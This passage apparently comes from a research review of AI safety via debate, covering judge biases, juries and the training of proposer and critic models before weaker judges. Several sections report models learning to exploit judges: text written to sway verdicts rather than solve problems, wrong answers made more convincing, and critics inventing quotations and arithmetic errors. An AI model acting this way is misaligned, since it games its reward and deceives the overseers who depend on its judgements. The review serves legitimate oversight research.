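When the judge of a debate about a story the judge can't see starts with no opinion, the debater with the right answer only has to supply evidence. But a person supervising an AI system will often already have a view, and if that view is wrong, the honest debater has to overturn it. Judges may also respond to how a debater argues, regardless of which side is right.

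### False beliefs about real technology

To study judges who start with wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues ran a second project, published in October 2026, with 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technical developments. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim that fitted a wider misconception. One such misconception is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. In a related pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false claim was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable.

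Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to stay consistent with the wider belief behind its claim. In the debate about supersonic flight, the first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off routes across America. The second replied that a country cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

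The judges were 507 people recruited online, and each took part in only one session. They first said which wider belief they held, and about half chose the false one. Then they picked one of the two specific claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again.

In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong claim, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right claim abandoned it. Consultancy changed the minds of a larger share of judges, but it corrected 16 of the 39 who started wrong and misled 18 of the 41 who started right, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

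The debate group's gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Before reading anything, this group did worse than the study's four other groups, which all scored between 50% and 52%. People who guess badly the first time tend to do better on a second try, whatever they read in between. Two of the other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, the number of people who were right rose from 157 of 324 (48.5%) to 190 (58.6%), a gain of about 10 points. Debate corrected 58 of the 167 people who had been wrong and misled 25 of the 157 who had been right, which is still a clear advantage for truth.

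Most of the improvement in the main experiment came from judges with the false wider belief. Only 9 of those 45 judges picked the right claim at first, and 20 did after the debate, so more than half were still wrong at the end. Among the 47 judges with the true wider belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33. Neither group was large enough for its change to be statistically significant on its own.

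Carro and colleagues also checked whether a debate corrected the misconception or only the claim being debated. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for people who answered the question they had read about. But these 89 people had started at 50.6%, and their improvement could be due to chance.

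### People with firmer opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than supersonic aircraft. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Copies of GPT-4o argued using scientific sources, and the judges could question them between rounds.

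Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 percentage points in the debates. The paper's summary reports a much larger benefit for mainstream judges because it compares debate with consultancy, which lowered their accuracy and raised that of the sceptics.

The consultancy sessions also show how truth can have an advantage while accuracy falls. When a consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. Accuracy still fell because wrong consultants contradicted correct first answers in 140 sessions, while right consultants contradicted incorrect first answers in only 83.

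### Model judges with and without a planted belief

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to weaker models. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the researchers also tested them after telling them to hold either the true or the false wider belief. The table gives the accuracy of five commercial models before and after the debate.

| Judge | No planted belief | True belief planted | False belief planted |
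|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Without a planted belief, only GPT-5.2 clearly benefited ($p = 0.044$). It corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes and made 2 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 mistakes but made 17 new ones, a decline that was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.068$). Claude's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

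Three small open models were all less accurate after a debate. Gemma 3 with four billion parameters fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the decline came from a preference for whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side opened the debate and 27% of the time when the false side did. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 83% and 42%. A judge like this gives the truth hardly any advantage, because its verdict depends so heavily on the order of the arguments.

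Oddly, GPT-5.2 and Claude gave the true answer more often after a debate if they had been given the true belief, and less often if they had been given the false one. One possible reason is that the debaters had to argue from the two wider beliefs, so the judge could tell from a debate which claim matched its planted belief. A model trying to stay in role would then do so more consistently. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their instructions. They told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Some of these results may therefore reflect how a model resolves conflicting instructions, which a person with a mistaken belief about aircraft doesn't have to do.

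Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges that imitated particular people, including their views on COVID-19. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ in how far the planted beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

People and models may have differed in the 2026 study because of what they already knew. Most of the human judges knew little about the topics, so a debater who mentioned Concorde gave them useful information. The models' training data had probably covered Concorde already. The debates could therefore correct only the few mistakes that a model made despite its knowledge and those that the researchers had told it to make. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, by contrast, model judges had no way of knowing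 the story, and they gained a great deal from debate.

### Style on either side

A judge with no prior opinion may still prefer how one side argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four short detective stories whose culprits are known. In one, a high school's star quarterback disappears before a big game. His mother has locked him in the television room because she thinks football is dangerous, but another possible explanation is that he staged it for attention.

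One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Both debaters had the full story and could not invent facts. The judges had not read the story and saw only six speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal from each side.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The styles relied on first impressions, faulty reasoning that readers tend to overlook, technical-sounding language, and length. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each style appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side, so the experiment could measure the effect of style separately from the effect of being right.

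Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit. Style shifted their verdicts towards the styled side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). At that effect size, a side that would win half its debates when both sides argue plainly would win about 59% if only it had the style and about 41% if only its opponent did.

Style helped whichever side had it, whether it was arguing for the truth or a falsehood. But the figure is an average over both, and the main analysis did not estimate separate effects for the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's. So the result shows that style can win verdicts for a falsehood, but not whether it helps truth and falsehood equally.

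No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports a general weakness for rhetoric but doesn't show which kinds cause it.

The way Liu and colleagues selected debates probably made the effect larger. Before showing a styled debate to people, they gave it to six model judges. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the styled side, compared with its verdict on the plain version, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. A style picked at random would presumably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win selects in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever moves the judge. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N sampling also kept the drafts that a model judge preferred.

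In every styled debate, only one side had the style, so Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when both sides use one. Two copies of a model trained to win would both learn the style, and the effects might then cancel out. They would not cancel out if falsehoods benefit more from rhetoric, or if the model is more willing to use it for one side than the other.

### How well the detective judges did

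Even apart from style, these judges were not very good at finding the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each order covered two of the four stories, so overall accuracy was a little above half. Truth had almost no advantage here, perhaps because the researchers chose the most suspicious innocent person in each story as the alternative suspect.

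Liu and colleagues interpret the 22-point gap as an effect of speaking order, which would make order more important than style. But the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could equally mean that the first two mysteries were easier to solve.

Recognising the style may have protected some judges. After giving their verdicts, judges had to say whether either side's arguments seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the styled side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, judges who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call its arguments biased.

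Judges who explained their decisions by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive or opportunity. In the quarterback's story, for example, his mother claims she realised he was missing when she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has already seen the lunch in his school locker. A judge who notices this contradiction doesn't have to decide which debater sounds more convincing. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, but they have not tested this. It might work less well for puzzles that don't depend on such evidence.

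### Juries

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, a majority is wrong 20% of the time however many judges there are. Protocols that narrow a dispute make this worse, because the debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. A dishonest debater who can steer the dispute towards questions every judge gets wrong may win much more than 20% of the time.

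Carro and colleagues tested the idea on human judges by combining the answers of those who had read the same debate separately. They formed 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%.

The improvement in the majorities is larger than the improvement in individual judges, but this follows from how voting works. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

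$$p^2(3-2p).$$

The formula gives a value higher than $p$ when $p$ is above one half and lower when it is below. Judges in the conditions these groups came from were right 58.6% of the time after a debate. For that value of $p$ the formula gives 63%, almost exactly the groups' accuracy. Before the debates the same judges were right slightly less than half the time, so voting lowered the starting accuracy and made the improvement look bigger.

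Voting would magnify the effect of rhetoric in the same way. If a style raised each judge's chance of favouring the side that used it from 50% to 58.6%, a majority of three judges would favour that side 63% of the time. A panel protects against a style only if some of its judges are unaffected by it.

Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. In one condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after, while their confidence rose by about five points.

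### When the minority is right

Carro and colleagues also set up panels of three or seven model judges. A majority of one held the true belief in some panels and the false belief in others. After reading a debate and answering, the judges discussed it for three rounds and answered again. Uniform panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew their judges from five models and gave them different invented backgrounds.

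Discussion mostly produced conformity. In uniform panels of three, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. If only conformity mattered, correct and wrong minorities would change their answers equally often, but correct minorities did so more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels and less often in the diverse ones. Carro and colleagues don't report how many minority judges these rates are based on, but their figures for all judges can be converted into counts.

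| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who were corrected | All judges who went from right to wrong | All judges who went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% | 81 of 1,188 | 75 of 1,188 |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% | 177 of 2,772 | 98 of 2,772 |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% | 56 of 1,188 | 99 of 1,188 |
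| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% | 141 of 2,772 | 308 of 2,772 |

The results from the uniform panels appear to contradict the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When in the minority, judges with the true belief were more confident than judges with the false belief, yet they gave way more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges.

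The evidence for this is weak. A panel of three can have at most one minority judge, so the first row compares fewer than 400 judges, and the debates they judged covered only about 100 pairs of claims. The difference between correct and wrong minorities in these panels was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Adjusting for confidence made the difference clearer, but the corrected $p$-value was still 0.22. The evidence for a difference between uniform and diverse panels is stronger, but only with seven judges ($p < 0.001$). With three, that difference could also be due to chance ($p = 0.21$).

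The results also have possible explanations that don't involve the persuasiveness of truth or falsehood. Carro and colleagues note that in the uniform panels, judges with the false belief may simply have followed their instructions more rigidly. The false belief took hold less firmly in the diverse panels, where judges gave right answers about 60% of the time before the debate, compared with about 51% in the uniform panels. The researchers had planted true and false beliefs in the same proportions in both. A wrong minority may have been easier to correct because its members had never fully adopted the belief. The diverse judges differed in both their underlying model and their invented background, so the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity helped.

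Requiring uniform panels of three to agree on one verdict did more harm. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop of 19 verdicts out of 386. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because about 16 panels failed to agree and were counted as wrong. Forced consensus may therefore have converted fewer panels to the wrong answer than the drop suggests.

These panels support the part of the jury proposal about shared errors. When most of a uniform panel had the false belief, its majority vote after a debate was right only 12% of the time with three judges and 21% with seven. Adding copies of a judge with the same misconception did little to correct it. Diverse panels improved when they discussed a debate, and with seven judges accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, the closest match to the jury that worked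 for people.

The panels also never faced a debater looking for their weak points. The debaters argued for claims that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the results show how a jury does on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the crucial test to be how a jury does on the worst claims a dishonest debater could lead it to. A diverse jury could do well on average even if all its members shared a few misconceptions.

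## Training models to win before a weaker judge

None of the debaters in those panel experiments had practised persuading the judges. A model supervised through debate would get that practice, because the judge's verdicts would be its training signal. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever got a high reward, and an argument that fools the judge gets as much reward as a sound one. Training can also produce arguments that picking the best of several drafts would almost never find.

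Models may also learn to fool a judge more easily than they learn the subject. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems and tested them on new ones. Models that trained on the correct answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on the new ones. When a judge supplied the reward, the difference was far smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while the maths changes. If so, a model could pick up habits from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere.

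### The training game

In the usual design, a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Training never changes the judge. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. Researchers don't assign the proposer a wrong answer to defend, whereas Arnesen and colleagues did so when they trained debaters on hidden texts. But the critic must always argue against the solution, whereas the untrained critics used by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the proposer. The problems usually come from mathematics, where researchers can check the final answers, and they use those answers only to measure the results, not to train the models.

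Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic under different instructions, reasoning privately before each turn. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

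The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate, and the proposer and critic were each rewarded with the share of verdicts they won. If six of the eight favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding it.

Kenton and colleagues compared this game with two others. In one, the judge ruled on the proposer's solution without hearing a critic. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it resembles consultancy in which the consultant chooses its own answer. In the other, the known answers replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on how much a model could learn from a judge's verdicts.

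They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If TP and FN count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TP}\cdot\mathrm{TN}-\mathrm{FP}\cdot\mathrm{FN}}{\sqrt{(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP})(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN})(\mathrm{TN}+\mathrm{FP})(\mathrm{TN}+\mathrm{FN})}}.$$

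Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to present its work so that the judge accepts 68 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.25. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, though it solves no more problems than before.

### Training without an opponent

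Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they trained the proposer without a critic. Its reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then declined. After 30% of training, about nine in ten solutions contained text that served to sway the verdict rather than solve the problem, and after 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

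In one problem from late in training, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Over the day the boss adds nine letters, one at a time and in order. By lunch the secretary has typed the eighth letter, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Any of the first seven letters may still be in the pile, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible piles. If $k$ of those letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, because the ninth letter can arrive at any point in the afternoon or may have been typed already. The total over all the piles is 704. The proposer answered 128, the number of piles, and repeatedly asserted that this was right. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted 128.

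Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case by letting a model judge itself. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrote several answers to each grade-school maths question, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for it to make convincing. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

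Zhou then showed answers from before and after this training to judges not used in the training. The "lead" in the table is the rate at which judges accepted right answers minus the rate at which they accepted wrong ones. It measures truth's advantage when a persuader has no opponent.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Lead of right answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, judging itself | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
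| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| First three judges, all required to agree | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

The model's wrong answers had also become more convincing to judges from other developers, so it had not just learned the quirks of one judge. When Zhou required three of these judges to agree and used their verdict as the training reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A panel gives little protection against a model trained on its verdicts if its members find the same kinds of answer plausible.

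The flat accuracy is less telling than the rest of the result, because accuracy rose by only about three percentage points even when Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers. The training was probably too short to teach much maths under any reward. The danger also depends on how often the model is wrong, since the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. When a model could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 percentage points. The effect appeared in only three of five training runs with a Gemma model.

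On these questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers when Zhou made it write down its own answer before assessing the one in front of it, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked through them. A judge that can solve only two-thirds, like the one in the DeepMind experiment, would reject many correct solutions to the problems it can't solve. On code, writing its own answer first made the smallest judge worse. Debate is meant for supervisors who can't work out the answer themselves, and Zhou treats it as a separate mechanism and did not test it.

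### What the critic changed

With a critic in the game, the judge's coefficient held steady for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%.$$

That percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be about 23%. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is really higher with a critic than without one, but they acknowledge that this probability is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

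They consider the lack of decline more important than the two-point gain. A developer who wants to stop training at the peak has to measure accuracy, which requires the correct answers that the judge is there to replace. A method that reaches 72.6% and then gets worse may therefore leave the developer with a model well below that.

The slower pace of debate training complicates this comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so the critic may not account for all of the delay. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training with a critic, which did not look like a slower version of training without one. When the researchers matched proposers against slightly earlier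 and later critics, neither side showed consistent improvement after that point.

Other changes to the single-player game didn't help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to exploit it faster, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Preliminary debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

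Some of what the critic learned was useful. One problem reduces to three positive numbers whose product is 1. Their sum and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible product of those two sums. The proposer showed that the sum of the numbers can't be less than about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal that value. The critic objected in fewer than 100 words that it couldn't. The judge worked through the objection and found that the numbers would all have to be equal to reach that value, but then each would be 1 and their sum would be 3. The judge rejected the solution, whose answer of about 15.86 was only slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97.

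The critic also attacked correct solutions. Its standard instructions were to confirm them, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved the same way in a run where its instructions were only to make the strongest case against the solution. It objected to real gaps in the reasoning, but also to supposed ambiguities in the wording of problems. The objections about wording occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority.

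### A judge that can barely check

The outcome therefore depended heavily on whether the judge could work through an objection for itself. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further. With the reply, the proposer trained before the weak judge became almost as accurate as one trained before the standard judge with a single critique. The reply brought no improvement with the standard judge, which was already resisting exploitation.

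This is some of the best evidence that refutation matters in debates between models, since replies had made little difference in debates with untrained models. But when arguing to the weak judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including made-up quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge often believed them. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The proposer's replies became more aggressive too. Even so, the judge's verdicts were more reliable when it saw the reply, and the solutions improved.

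### Models told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning and reach a wrong answer. At first it followed the instruction, though not always well. In one solution it showed that its method produced no answer and then gave one anyway, and in another it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as under ordinary instructions.

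Right answers must have been the easier way to earn reward, because the proposer would have had no reason to abandon the instruction if wrong solutions had won as often. But much of this advantage came from the judge alone, since the proposer also learned to ignore the instruction when there was no critic. With the weak judge and no critic, it first learned to answer correctly and then exploited the judge.

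Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to argue to the weak judge for whichever verdict was wrong. Early in training, these critics were vague and often missed obvious errors or accepted faulty maths. Later, they made up arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. The same rewards pushed the proposer towards the truth but did not stop the critic from lying. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic.

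Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction is a mild form of misalignment. A model can drop it as soon as following it lowers its reward. They did not test models that earlier training had made deceptive.

### Critics that win without being right

The main result also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote much longer messages and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work for a wider audience that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

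A subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can prevent a full explanation. But the limit also addresses one known weakness. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, but at 150 the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. A stronger model might still find a way to exploit the judge in 50 words. In an October 2026 review of this research, Carro and colleagues described debate as a promising way to train models but judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

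The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. Asking the judge to rule on the final answer creates another difficulty. A flawed solution can still end with the right number, so finding a real error doesn't settle the verdict, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Alice loses once Bob finds the false claim.

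In one experiment, a critic that could learn to recognise the truth had trouble learning to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues froze a set of solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Unlike in the main game, this critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or hard to change.

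### Easier problems and longer critiques

A smaller project at about the same time found that critics' baseless objections could mislead the judge more and more while the proposer's solutions kept improving. The researchers used competition problems that their model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, could already largely solve. They tried debates with a single critique and longer ones in which the proposer replied and the critic spoke again.

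With a small Llama model as judge, both kinds of debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. In the longer debates, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. With the Qwen model itself as judge, the decline was slower and milder. That judge had been almost perfect at the start, and adding a critic made no clear difference to the solutions.

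| | DeepMind experiment | Smaller project |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Largely within the model's ability |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoning at length | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on each critique | At most 150 words | 768 tokens, several times as long |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer when it could reply | Critic |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose and then held steady | Rose |
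| Reliability of judge | Held steady for most of training | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the other team's problems, which they think were so easy that it had to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few errors to find, so it has to win by other means. But that can't be the whole explanation, because about three-quarters of the DeepMind proposer's solutions were also correct at its peak, and the DeepMind critic also learned to attack nearly everything.

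The judge and the limits on the critic probably mattered more. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic also won with bluffs. When they removed the word limit, their results were worse than the smaller project's. The speaking order may also have contributed in the longer debates. The DeepMind proposer spoke last and could answer a bluff, but the smaller project's proposer couldn't answer the critic's final speech.

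The smaller project is weaker evidence because its main results come from one run of each method, and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. They considered the improvement in solutions promising and thought the exploitation of the judge might be their most important finding.

### Selecting critiques instead of training critics

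In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by selecting among many model outputs, which let it optimise the proposer and the critic separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model judged every combination, and its probability of answering "yes" served as the score.

If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$, perfect play by both sides would give

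$$\max_a\,\min_c\,J(a,c),$$

so the proposer would choose the solution that holds up best under the most damaging critique. Arcadia Alignment used a milder version, best-of-$n$ selection from a pool of $N$ items. If the $n$ draws are random and can repeat, the item with the $r$th-lowest score wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, selects the most damaging critiques.

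The main figure covers ten programming questions. Without a critic, stronger selection of solutions raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Across 28 questions in three domains, a critic generally helped. The reply also helped on visual puzzles, but it lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Debate helped more than giving the proposer extra words to reason with on code and puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better on proofs.

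However, selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, which makes each solution's score less noisy. Choosing the harshest critique added little except in coding debates with replies.

This appears to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a frozen critic doesn't help, perhaps because selection among 50 solutions stops early, whereas a proposer in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic might start to help once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one. Its sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and selection within one question can't reveal a habit that fools the judge on every question.

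The effect also varied by question. Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because the better critics named an input that made the program fail. On one question where selection hurt, even the most damaging critiques gave no such input.

In one of the supposed successes, the critique that convinced the judge relied on a false figure. The program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a set of branches, and the proposer had guessed a formula from one example. For two branches of length one, the critique gave the correct answer as 4 and the formula's answer as 6. The formula does give 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one end and then four on average to reach the other. A less successful critique miscalculated the correct answer as 6 and so treated the formula as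 correct for that case. Selection favoured the false figure of 4 because it led the judge to reject the program, which was wrong.

### Accurate solutions from dishonest arguments

A proposer can learn to be accurate from debates in which the critic lies, because its training depends on the difference between how often right and wrong solutions win. Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are right, and let $p_T$ and $p_F$ be the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong solutions after hearing the critic. The proposer's average reward is

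$$a\,p_T+(1-a)\,p_F=p_F+a\,(p_T-p_F).$$

The proposer is rewarded for solving more problems as long as $p_T$ is greater than $p_F$. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions ($p_T$) and 50% of wrong ones ($p_F$), and the critic learns to bluff so well that both rates fall by 40 points. If 70% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy drops from 78% to 62%. But an extra right solution still adds as much to the proposer's expected reward as before, so the proposer's accuracy can keep improving while the judge's verdicts get worse, as happened in the smaller project.

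The proposer can also raise its reward by making wrong solutions more convincing, as Zhou's model did. This increases $p_F$ and closes the gap. A critic that keeps adapting makes this strategy harder. But if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly everything, both rates approach zero and the gap also closes. The proposer then gains little by being right, which may be why accuracy collapsed when the DeepMind critic had no word limit.

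Kenton and colleagues would count the method as working even if the critic lied, provided that the proposer's answers were correct. In their plan, developers keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. They are still unhappy with their trained critic, which mixed real objections with superficial attempts to sway the judge.

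Their result therefore answers a narrower question than the one asked in 2018 by Irving and colleagues, who hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both players. In these experiments, honesty became the proposer's best strategy, at least when the judge was good enough and the critic had to be brief, but the critic did better by objecting whether or not it had found a mistake. A person who read one of these debates to decide whether to trust a particular solution would often be reading an objection from a critic that had found no mistake.

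The model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's speeches even if developers discard them. The same network played both roles, so developers who deployed it for its accurate solutions would be deploying a model they had also rewarded for misleading a judge. Kenton and colleagues want debate training partly because rewarding bad behaviour by mistake can make a model misbehave more widely. No one has yet tested whether rewarding a critic's bluffs has that effect. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

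## Persuasion when no one can reply

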